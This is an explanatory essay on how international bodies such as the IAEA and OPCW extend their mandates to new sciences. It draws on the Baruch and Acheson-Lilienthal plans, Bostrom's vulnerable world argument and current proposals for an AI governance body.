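# How an international body for one dangerous science takes on others, and what can limit it

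## What such a body is and what it means to extend it

States sometimes respond to the dangers of a new science by creating an international organisation for that science alone. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to deal with nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 1997 to deal with toxic chemicals. Both have inspectors, laboratories and a yearly budget. A danger may later appear in a science that has no such organisation. If governments want to act soon, and only one agency has staff who know how to inspect a site, test a sample and keep a state's secrets, its members must decide whether to make it responsible for the new danger as well or create another agency.

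The IAEA, for example, is a nuclear agency, but it now helps laboratories read the genetic code of viruses. If states ever create an agency for artificial intelligence (AI), they will have to decide whether it has any authority over the same kind of genetic data.

A dedicated body is an international organisation that states create to manage the risks of one field of science or technology. Its mandate is the set of purposes and powers that its member states have given it, in its founding charter or by later decision. The IAEA's charter, called the Statute, sets out purposes and powers in separate articles. Under Article II, the agency's purpose is to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity" while ensuring, so far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes. Article III lists what the agency may do to pursue that purpose, from training scientists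 to setting safety standards.

Mandate expansion is any growth of a body's work or powers into a field or function that its founders did not assign to it. The term is neutral, since members may vote for an expansion openly and for good reasons. Critics often speak of mission creep, a narrower term for expansion that happens gradually and without a clear decision by the members. Whether a body has expanded depends on what its charter already covers. The IAEA's founders wrote health into its Statute, so the agency needed no new mandate to support radiotherapy for cancer patients, however remote that may seem from controlling bombs.

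### Three kinds of growth

A body can move into a new field. The Financial Action Task Force is an intergovernmental group that the United States and its allies set up to fight money laundering. It later took on the financing of terrorism, as *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* mentions in passing (Patrick and Barton 2024, Carnegie Endowment). Its skills carried over because tracing a terrorist's money is similar to tracing a criminal's. The IAEA also moved into a new field by helping with viruses, though the overlap in skills is less obvious.

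A body can also acquire a new function within its existing field. IAEA inspectors at first concentrated on nuclear material that governments had declared. After the discovery of secret programmes in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s, the agency adopted a Model Additional Protocol in 1997, a template for a further agreement that each state may sign. Such an agreement gives inspectors more authority to look for sites that a government has hidden, so their job now includes searching for undeclared nuclear material as well as checking what states declare.

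Small offices take on new functions too. In 2006 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans such weapons, created a support unit to service their meetings and help members carry out the treaty. At later conferences they added tasks, including running a database that matches requests for assistance with offers, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025).

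Such a body can also grow to cover new actors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW administers, places its duties on states. In October 2017 the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, declared that chemical weapons in the hands of non-state actors threatened the treaty's object and purpose, and that anyone who tried to make or use them must be held accountable. Since 2018 the organisation has belonged to the United Nations' counter-terrorism compact, where it has worked alongside the police organisation INTERPOL. These details come from the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025).

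It is debatable whether this last case was an expansion. In 2001 the same Council had reasoned that carrying out the treaty in full already helped to counter terrorism. On that reading, the later work only spelled out an existing duty. Many disputes about mandates are over whether a power is new or follows from the existing text.

One decision can extend a body in several ways. If states told an AI agency to license companies that make DNA, the agency would enter a new field, perhaps take on a new function, and deal directly with firms.

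### Service and control

A town's fire brigade might start offering first-aid classes, or it might gain the right to close restaurant kitchens for poor hygiene. Both would extend its work beyond fires, but only the closures would be binding.

Service expansion is growth in the help that a body offers, such as training and equipment, which states may refuse. Control expansion is growth in a body's power to inspect, license, restrict or accuse. The OPCW does both kinds of work. Its services include a September 2025 course on laboratory methods for identifying chemicals, in which the State of Palestine took part after asking for training. Its control powers include what its treaty calls a challenge inspection, which any member may demand at short notice in any other member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can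 stop the inspection.

Control also rests on consent, because no state has to join the treaty. But while a state consents to a service each time it asks for one, it consents to inspection when it ratifies the treaty, and that consent binds later governments that may regret it. Proposals to widen a body's control therefore usually deserve closer scrutiny than proposals to widen its services.

The two overlap more than their definitions suggest. The IAEA uses "safeguards" to mean the accounting checks and inspections that show whether nuclear material has gone into weapons. Under the agency's Statute, a state that obtains material or equipment through the agency must accept safeguards on it, while other activities come under safeguards only if the states concerned request it. The founders thus made control a condition of receiving a service. A general duty came later, with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation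 Treaty of 1970, which obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Anyone who classifies a new programme therefore has to check the conditions attached to its help, whatever the programme is called.

### Reading genetic code and writing it

Every organism has its building instructions stored in long molecules of DNA or, in many viruses, RNA. Biologists write these instructions as a string using only four letters. Pathogen sequencing means reading the string of a disease-causing organism. A laboratory runs a sample from a sick person or animal through a machine, which produces the string as a text file. The file for the virus that causes COVID-19 is about 30,000 letters long, short enough to fit in a pamphlet.

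Doctors and veterinarians use such files to identify diseases. By comparing files from many patients, health officials can trace how an infection spread between towns and see whether the organism is changing in ways that could stop a test or vaccine from working. Sequencing has become much cheaper. Patrick and Barton report that the first human genome took thirteen years and $2.7 billion to sequence, while by 2024 the same job took less than a day and cost about $600. A human genome is about 100,000 times longer than that of the COVID-19 virus, so ordinary public laboratories can now afford to sequence pathogens, and most of the people who do this are trying to stop an outbreak.

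Nucleic acid synthesis is the opposite operation. A customer sends a written sequence to a company, which makes the DNA or RNA to order. Researchers depend on this for vaccines, tests and basic science. With synthesis, a written sequence can sometimes replace a physical sample, and it is far easier to send across borders.

The security concern is about what people do with sequence data once they have it. Someone might order a dangerous sequence from a synthesis company, or use a large collection of sequences to train an AI model that proposes new ones. Patrick and Barton take this danger seriously, but add that making and spreading a deadly virus remains beyond the vast majority of amateurs, who lack the skill, materials and equipment. They recommend stricter screening of synthesis orders, better standards in laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and safeguards on AI systems, but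 no limits on sequencing. The chair of the BWC's working group has since raised the AI concern with diplomats, opening a session in August 2026 by citing recent reports of AI-designed viruses unknown in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

The choice of target in a mandate determines who bears the burden. Controls on sequencing would fall mostly on hospitals and veterinary services, while controls on synthesis would fall on the companies that make DNA and on their customers.

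### Who governs what now

Nuclear material has the most developed system. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Verification here means collecting evidence, by inspection, records or sensors, on whether states keep their commitments. Even this system depends on governments granting access. In 2025 the agency could not verify Iran's previously declared stock of highly enriched uranium, according to a statement by the European Union's diplomatic service to the agency's board (EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026)). The same statement says the agency reached its "broader conclusion" for 75 states, meaning it found that all of their nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

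By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 4,891 inspections of industrial sites and 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons. All 72,304 tons of chemical weapons that its members had declared had been destroyed. Four states remained outside the treaty: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. By October 2025, no member had requested a challenge inspection, so the organisation's most intrusive power remained untested in practice. Syria showed how far a determined government could frustrate routine inspections. OPCW staff were never able to confirm that its 2013 declaration was complete, and they documented chemical attacks there after it had joined.

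Biological weapons have a treaty but no agency. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has 189 member states and a support unit of four people, which sits inside the UN's disarmament office in Geneva and has no power to monitor anyone. Patrick and Barton put the convention's 2023 budget at $2.1 million, against $83.5 million for the chemical weapons agency (OPCW) and $387 million for the nuclear agency (IAEA). Instead of being inspected, members send one another yearly reports on their laboratories, outbreaks and vaccine plants. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, a record 113 members, about three-fifths of the total, reported on 2024.

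Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the BWC, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A working group has been trying again since 2023. CBW Events reports the support unit's calculation that, by the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report. That figure makes agreement look closer than it is, because the group decides by consensus and one objection can block the whole text. The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December. An agreement then would not by itself start laboratory inspections, since much of the argument over verification is about what a further working group may discuss and whether the results could bind anyone.

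A state that suspects a biological attack can turn to the UN Secretary-General, who may investigate with the help of a roster of experts and laboratories. The UN's disarmament office maintains the roster and held a training course in July 2026 (UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026)). By 2024, Secretaries-General had used this mechanism three times to investigate alleged chemical attacks, but never to investigate biological ones.

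The World Health Organization (WHO) is the international body responsible for disease outbreaks. The International Health Regulations bind its members to report events that could become international emergencies. WHO can question a government and offer to send a team, but it cannot enter a country uninvited. Patrick and Barton think its strength is investigating natural outbreaks, and doubt that it is the right body to investigate an attack. Pathogen sequencing, as a tool for tracking disease, is closer to WHO's work than to that of any weapons inspectorate.

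No worldwide agency has binding powers over AI. The European Union's AI Act is law, but only in the EU. In 2025 the UN General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts, which assesses evidence and publishes reports but cannot set or enforce rules, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the technology is closing* (2026). The panel estimates that the United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading systems, so an agency without those two countries would have little to inspect.

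### Why the existing agency has an advantage

Path dependence is the way an early choice makes later choices that build on it cheaper or easier than the alternatives. Once states have paid for an agency's laboratories, trained its inspectors and agreed on its legal privileges, they pay only the extra cost of a further task. A new agency needs a treaty, ratifications, a headquarters and years of recruitment. In 2020 the president of Kazakhstan proposed one for biological safety, modelled on the IAEA, and Patrick and Barton judged that it would be hard to negotiate because Washington, Beijing and Moscow would all have to agree. Path dependence is a tendency and not a law, as the OPCW shows. Its members have never given it the job of inspecting biological weapons, although it would have been an obvious choice on cost alone. It has had inspectors since 1997 and access to laboratories, and its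 treaty already covers toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The savings from using an existing agency matter little to a government that does not want inspectors in the field at all.

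## Deciding whether one field's risks justify a dedicated body

Most dangerous technologies have no international body of their own. National governments license explosives and approve medicines, and they rely on shared standards when products cross borders. A dedicated body costs money and takes some authority away from its members, so anyone who proposes one should explain why national rules, or several existing organisations, would fail.

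### Conditions for a dedicated body

The case for a dedicated body is strongest when three things are true of the field. Its harms cross borders, so one state's carelessness can hurt even careful states. Rivalry keeps governments from setting limits alone, because each would accept them if the others did but none wants to go first. And the dangerous activity depends on something scarce that inspectors can monitor, such as a material or a type of machine.

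Cross-border harm alone rarely justifies international inspectors. A badly maintained aircraft can crash in another country, but every government wants aircraft to land safely, so the International Civil Aviation Organization can set standards and leave national regulators to apply them. Standards are less useful where a government gains by cheating. Each state then wants independent evidence about its rivals, which a national regulator cannot supply.

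Inspectors can collect that evidence only if there is something to inspect. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, so the IAEA can keep accounts of them. Biology has no equivalent, because organisms reproduce and a genetic sequence is a file that anyone can copy. The companies that make DNA to order are the nearest thing to a bottleneck. AI is in between, because the leading systems need very large clusters of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. But most of the computing power is in two rival countries, the United States and China. According to PRI, an investor network, the United States alone has 75 per cent of the capacity in the 500 largest known clusters.

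A field may still need a body to train, advise and set standards even if it depends on nothing scarce that the body could monitor. If the founders also give that body powers of control, it will mostly be unable to use them.

### The first proposal, in 1946

In January 1946, less than six months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution, 1(I), which created an Atomic Energy Commission. The commission was to propose ways to share scientific information, keep atomic energy peaceful, and safeguard against cheating. It was also to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction", so its task was wider than its name from the start.

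Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, addressed the commission that June in the speech now called *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Building on the State Department's recent Acheson–Lilienthal report, he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. It would also promote peaceful uses and do its own research, so that its staff would know enough to recognise misuse.

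Control of raw materials was central to the scheme. The Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of both. Baruch expected this to make inspection easier, because if only the Authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, anyone else seen running one would clearly be in violation.

None of these powers covered other weapons. But Baruch told the delegates that no country would give up a winning weapon without protection against others, including bacteriological, biological and gas weapons. He said that if states found a way to control the atom, they could reasonably hope to prevent the use of those weapons as well.

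Baruch made two arguments that lead to different designs. If a state that gives up one weapon becomes more exposed to the rest, control in a single field is unstable, and founders should cover several fields from the start. If governments learn from success with one weapon how to handle the next, founders should start with the field they can manage and extend control later. Baruch's design followed the argument about learning, since his Authority would have dealt only with atomic energy.

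Two years later another UN committee, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, had to decide which weapons fell within its remit. In August 1948 it defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons of comparable destructive effect. The last category depends on a weapon's effect, not the science behind it, so it can cover inventions unforeseen in 1948. However, the committee did not authorise any organisation to decide when a new invention qualifies.

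By then Baruch's plan had little chance of being adopted. He had insisted that no state be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation, and that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once an adequate system of control was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, would have had to accept foreign inspectors and foreign control of its uranium while its rival was still armed. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban the weapons and destroy the existing stock. The commission approved a version of the American proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted them.

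The failure shows that the rivalry that makes a body necessary can also prevent states from creating it. Because governments never created the Authority, the failure doesn't show how well it would have worked, or test the argument about the alphabet. Later history gives that argument mixed support. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, states banned biological and then chemical weapons, but they wrote a separate treaty each time, and the biological one did not provide for inspectors.

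### The argument for a general capacity

The 1948 definition allowed for weapons not yet invented. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that such inventions are a reason to strengthen global governance in general. His is the most developed case for thinking beyond one field at a time.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He thinks humanity has avoided one by luck. In the early 1930s, no physicist could have known that nuclear bombs would need rare material and a large industry. If glass, metal and a battery had been enough, any resentful student could have destroyed a city.

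Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would choose mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

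He next considers more modest remedies. Governments can keep dangerous information secret, but others will rediscover it. They can restrict materials, which works well for uranium but would be useless for glass and batteries. They can threaten punishment, but some people do not care whether they get caught. More careful risk assessment helps only if somebody acts on it. Each remedy protects against only some black balls.

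One of the two remaining general remedies is global governance strong enough to make rival states cooperate. Suppose a new weapon gives a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first. All states would be safer if none had it, but none can trust the others to abstain. An institution that could forbid the weapon everywhere, and inspect as intrusively as necessary, would solve the problem. It could do this whether the weapon came from biology, drones or a science that does not yet exist, because the difficulty in each case is getting rivals to cooperate. A dedicated body can't offer such general protection because its founders have to name the field in advance.

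The other remedy is policing within states, for technologies that individuals could use. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, with software monitoring the recordings for signs of an attack. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Global governance would still have a role, since a single state that declined to monitor its citizens could be the source of a global catastrophe.

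This part of the argument applies most directly when there is no scarce material to monitor. An agency that can track uranium has little reason to monitor people. If the ingredients of a disaster are in every household, the agency can only monitor behaviour, so controlling the technology would mean watching the public.

Bostrom also argues against waiting for the danger to appear, because there could be only days of warning. International negotiations can take decades even when everyone accepts the stakes, as nuclear disarmament shows.

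Comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against a wide range of dangers, which is a reason to favor them. He calls the strength of that reason "roughly proportional" to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not estimate that probability, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

The expected benefit of stronger governance is *p* × *r* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that a black ball exists, *r* is the share of the resulting risk that stronger governance would remove, and *L* is the size of the loss. This formula is not in his paper. Halving *p* halves the expected benefit but does not reduce the drawbacks in the same way, because people would live under the new powers even if no black ball ever appeared.

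Bostrom concedes that those drawbacks could be severe. Better tools of social control could protect a despot from rebellion, and people who know they are being recorded may stop saying anything unusual. A global institution would reduce useful competition between states and create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology took hold in it, no independent country would be left to show that another system works better. It might also seem less legitimate than a national government and be more prone to bureaucratic decay. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

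Critics see these drawbacks as a second catastrophe, about as bad as the one the institution is meant to prevent. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government would make lasting tyranny more likely because it would have no foreign rivals. In a 2013 passage that Bostrom quotes, Sanchez argued similarly that a government might use a domestic surveillance system scrupulously for years, but that the system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful if the wrong people gained control of it. If permanent tyranny would be about as bad as the disaster, only the probabilities matter. If, for illustration, *p* is 20 per cent and *r* is one half, stronger governance removes a 10 per cent chance of disaster, so it does more harm than good if it adds more than a 10 per cent chance of tyranny.

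Bostrom has two main replies. First, designers can divide the power, for instance by requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system will operate, though he admits that the chance of achieving this in practice needs further study. Second, tyranny is possible even without such a system. Governments that had just lost several cities would probably hurry to build something harsher, so a careful project begun in calm times might lower the overall risk. This second reply depends on a forecast of how governments behave after a disaster, which he supports with a scenario rather than evidence.

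Even if both replies succeed, the argument supports only the ability to settle conflicts in which failure would mean devastation. Bostrom says that this need not include an ability to make states cooperate on other matters. His practical suggestions are also specific to particular fields. In biology, they include better tracking of key materials and equipment, stricter customer checks by suppliers, and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention. Someone who wants to widen an existing agency would still have to show that the particular extension reduces the danger of such devastation.

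### One body or several

A separate question is whether a single organisation should handle even one field's problems. Cihon, Maas and Kemp address it in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) by drawing on the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree and identify six considerations.

| Consideration | Effect on the case for one body | Historical example |
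|---|---|---|
| Political power | Strengthens it | Negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with the World Trade Organization (WTO). |
| Efficiency and participation | Strengthens it | Hundreds of environmental agreements, some of them overlapping, left governments paying for many separate meetings and reports. |
| Slowness and brittleness | Weakens it | Nineteen countries agreed tariff cuts in 8 months in 1947, while 125 parties needed 91 months in the round that began in 1986. |
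| Breadth against depth | Weakens it | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement of 2015 so that the United States could join. |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Rich countries moved intellectual property from a UN trade body to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing states. |
| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Separate trade agreements eventually merged into the WTO, but this took decades. |

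Political power also matters when bodies contradict one another. From 1987 the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. No organisation had the authority to settle the conflict between ozone and climate protection, and governments took decades to amend the treaty.

Cihon and colleagues use "brittleness" to mean that a central body may fail to adapt, or may come under the influence of the interests it is supposed to restrain. They cite the complaints about corporate influence on WHO during the 2009 influenza pandemic and the International Labour Organization's difficulty reforming itself in the 1990s. When one body handles every issue, a single failure affects them all. A weak central body can also do harm because governments may point to its existence as a reason not to create a better one.

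Forum shopping means choosing the venue that suits one's own interests. Powerful states usually gain most from it, but campaigners have used it too. When talks on landmines stalled in one UN forum, they took the issue elsewhere and obtained the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the weapons. They could not have done this if a single body had held exclusive authority over the issue.

These examples illustrate the argument but do not test it. The two tariff rounds differed in the size of the cuts and the decade as well as the number of countries, so the extra 83 months cannot all be attributed to the larger membership. The paper is suitably cautious, concluding that a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could be an improvement, but that a badly designed one could be worse than leaving matters to several organisations, because states would find it hard to replace. For AI in 2020, it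 recommended watching whether existing organisations conflicted, cooperated or left gaps before deciding whether to create a dedicated body.

The emphasis on a coherent set of issues is also relevant to any later expansion. Adding a second science to a body may save money on staff and buildings, but it puts more issues at risk from one failure and gives states another reason to refuse strict rules in the original field.

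### The argument over an AI body

Governments now face this choice with AI. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked it at the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, and the talks moved to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. By September 2026 the proposals before governments were much more ambitious.

A body can be narrow or broad both in the fields it covers and in what it may do within them. Almost everyone in the current debate wants a body for AI alone, so most of the disagreement is about its functions.

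On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, meaning the most capable systems. According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), the call urges UN members to build on existing mechanisms and to explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Leaders or senior officials from at least 18 countries endorsed it, including Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya, but the published list of supporters does not include the United States or China. The proposal covers only one class of AI systems, though its functions are fairly broad because they include verification.

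António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the call. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that he later told a summit in Barbados that states should agree by the following year on a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight. This proposal also covers only AI, although a "framework" could be much weaker than an agency. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that a candidate to succeed him had gone further and asked for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons. That comparison implies strong powers of control in a single field.

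Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former director of the OPCW, also appeal to precedent in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Their precedents are fields with separate organisations, which fits a narrow body better than a broad one. So does Robinson's 2024 call for an international AI safety body, which repeated a call that The Elders, a group of former leaders to which she belongs, first made in May 2023.

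*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the council on 23 September. Both men have asked for treaties on AI safety. Such treaties would cover a single field, but a treaty can exist without an agency to run it. The next day, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded to the UN debate for the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk. He welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said that the situation required practical solutions.

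In *Foreign Affairs*, Trager (2026), a governance researcher at Oxford, proposes a new standard-setting body for AI alone, modeled on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. He proposes this instead of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development, which he sees little hope of at present. Members would agree on safety standards and write them into national law, and the body would certify which countries had complied. It would not send inspectors into companies.

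Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration rather than a treaty. It examines whether governments police their banks properly and puts those that fail on a grey list or a blacklist. Banks elsewhere then avoid the listed countries. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed themselves to the standards. For AI, Trager suggests that members could refuse to trade chips, cloud computing and advanced models with countries that fall short. The body would monitor compliance using data from cloud companies and through agreements with developers. He thinks governments could set it up within months.

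The proposed body would cover one field with a small staff, but it would still have power over countries, because declaring one unsafe would cut off its access to chips. It would have this power even if its staff never visited a laboratory. Its informality could also make its remit easy to extend. Trager notes with approval that the Financial Action Task Force adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of September 2001. A body without a treaty can respond that quickly because its changes do not need ratification by parliaments, which therefore have no chance to reject them.

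Other proposals go much further. The undated *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* describes a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, a joint research laboratory and a mechanism for settling disputes. A core group of states could begin, but the rules would eventually have to apply everywhere. This design and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), both combine a very broad set of functions with a narrow field. The draft treaty concedes that its controls would create some authoritarian risk.

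The United States government wants neither a narrow body nor a broad one. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. PRI also lists the country as an opponent of centralised governance at the UN. In September 2026 President Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times describes as mainly about self-regulation.

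This opposition is the hardest problem for every proposal, and Trager has the most specific answer. He expects both the United States and China to join if enough of their trading partners do, and he notes that other countries control essential supplies. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-making machines, Germany exports specialised optics, South Korea sells memory, and Japan and Taiwan supply manufacturing materials. But the comparison with banking is weakest here. Banks fear a blacklist partly because they could lose access to dollars, and the United States supported the task force from the start. An AI body would have to put pressure on the United States itself, through supplier countries that depend on American customers and, in several cases, on American military protection.

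## Drawing the line around what the body may control

After choosing a field, founders have to write a charter that sets two boundaries. The outer one marks the field itself, such as nuclear energy, and the inner one separates the activities the body will control from those it will leave to states and companies. The wording determines how far the body can later expand without its members' approval. If a charter covers only uranium, members must amend it before the body can deal with viruses. A body whose charter covers "dangerous materials" could add viruses itself, provided it has the authority to decide what is dangerous.

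### The test for danger in 1946

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the US State Department released in March 1946, was an early and unusually careful attempt to draw such boundaries. Five consultants wrote it for a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity agency, led the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory. Baruch adapted their scheme for the plan he presented to the UN three months later.

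As in Baruch's version, an international Atomic Development Authority would carry out the dangerous nuclear activities itself and license the rest, so the definition of "dangerous" determined which activities it would run. Making an atomic weapon involves three main problems: obtaining the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning that material into a weapon. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it offered a solution to any one of them. Uranium mining qualified, even though a mine alone is not enough to make a bomb. So did any reactor that could produce bomb material after minor changes to the way it was run.

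Under this test, an activity counted as safe only if, with minimal supervision, it was physically incapable of contributing to a weapon, whoever ran it and whatever they intended. Rival governments cannot easily check one another's motives, but engineers can work out what a plant is able to produce.

The consultants used the test to sort activities into dangerous and safe. The dangerous ones were the prospecting, mining and refining of uranium (and, to a lesser extent, thorium), the enrichment of uranium, the operation of reactors and separation plants that make plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. The safe ones included the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and science, and small research reactors with fuel too small in quantity and too poor in quality for a bomb. The consultants also counted some large power reactors as safe, but called them a more marginal case.

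The consultants rejected a monopoly over all nuclear work, though it would have been much easier to define, because it "would be hard to live under". They expected its restrictions to irritate people, encourage deceit and eventually end public support for the whole scheme. Leaving much of the field open would also keep the Authority's staff in contact with outside experts, which would help keep the organisation from becoming inbred. The Authority could still do safe work as long as others were free to do it too, so it could offer services across the whole field while having exclusive control over only the dangerous part.

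In practice, the two parts were not fully separate, because the fuel for safe power reactors had to come from dangerous plants. Those plants would generate about as much electricity as the safe reactors, so the consultants concluded that about half of any large nuclear power industry would inevitably be an international monopoly.

### Who may move the line

The consultants did not expect their lists to last, because the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". They warned that an agency unqualified to re-examine that line could not deserve confidence. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* notes that the line could shift in either direction, so the Authority might have to give up control of some activities as well as take over new ones.

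*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommends that the charter define the clear cases at both ends and set a procedure for settling doubtful cases and reclassifying activities as knowledge changed. Some changes would need approval from the individual nations, some from a UN organ such as the Security Council, and the Authority could make others by administrative action. The consultants thought it would be difficult to decide which changes needed which approval, and left that to the negotiators.

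Each level has a weakness. Asking every nation is slow, and each can refuse. The Security Council can meet within hours, but any of its five permanent members can block a decision. The Authority would be the quickest and best informed, but it would be deciding the extent of its own power.

A drafter could assign each decision according to what is changing. The Authority might decide whether a new type of reactor passes the existing test. The UN organ might move a whole class of activity from one list to the other. Changing the test itself might require the nations' consent.

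None of this would have moved the outer boundary. Because the test refers to the steps in making an atomic weapon, the Authority could not have used it to take over a germ laboratory, however dangerous the laboratory was. A test based on harm alone would have no such limit. The UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction would therefore be risky to use in a charter, because it includes future weapons of comparable effect.

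### Denatured fuel

The borderline case on the safe list was a power reactor running on denatured fuel. Denaturing plutonium or uranium-235 means mixing it with another form of the same element, so that it still works as fuel but is much less suitable for a bomb. The consultants judged that removing the added form would take a complex installation and considerable skill. They thought that making an effective weapon from the mixture itself would require "a very major scientific and technical effort", if it was possible at all. A government that seized the fuel from one reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. The consultants were therefore willing to leave such reactors in national or private hands under light supervision.

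They also wrote that the line needed constant reconsideration because technical developments might alter the situation, and gave denatured fuel as their example. Baruch was more sceptical of denaturing. That June, he told the UN that the public had overestimated it as a safety measure.

The judgement was more accurate for uranium than for plutonium. Most power reactors now run on uranium containing well under 20 per cent uranium-235. The IAEA calls uranium below that level low-enriched and does not regard it as directly usable in a bomb. It still keeps account of this uranium because enriching it further has become easier since 1946, with centrifuge plants much smaller than the wartime factories. The consultants were wrong about plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a nuclear device made with plutonium that it later described as reactor-grade, and it made the test public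 in 1977. The IAEA now treats almost every mixture of plutonium isotopes as usable in weapons.

If a charter had listed denatured plutonium as safe, members would have had to amend the charter to correct the mistake, probably after companies had invested in reactors that used the fuel. A charter that let the Authority reclassify fuels would have allowed a faster correction, but only if the Authority knew about the mistake. The American government kept the test from the public for fifteen years. A body that can change what it controls therefore also needs its own source of knowledge about what it should control. The consultants' plan would have partly met this need by allowing only the Authority to do research on atomic explosives.

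### Four ways to draft a boundary

Treaty drafters have mostly used four methods, often in combination.

A closed list names everything a treaty covers, and only a formal amendment can add to it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the warships its members had to scrap, so nobody could dispute whether a particular ship was on the list. This method gives members the most protection against mandate expansion. It works well for large objects that take years to build, but it misses anything invented after the signing.

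Drafters can instead put the list in an annex that members may change more easily than the treaty itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex of three lists, called schedules, which determine much of what states must declare and inspectors may check. In 2019 members added the Novichok nerve agents, about twenty months after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. It was the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect in 1997. An amendable annex can therefore cover new things, but only after somebody has noticed them and enough governments agree. The rules on what the annex may contain also limit how far the body can expand. If members may add only chemicals, they cannot use the annex to extend the body's control to anything else.

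The same convention's basic prohibition depends on purpose, not on its schedules. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research or protection against chemical attack, and has types and quantities that fit that purpose. Novichok weapons were therefore illegal even before they were added to the schedules. Chlorine, which is legal for treating water, is illegal in a bomb. This rule covers new substances automatically, but inspectors have to infer intentions from quantities, equipment and records.

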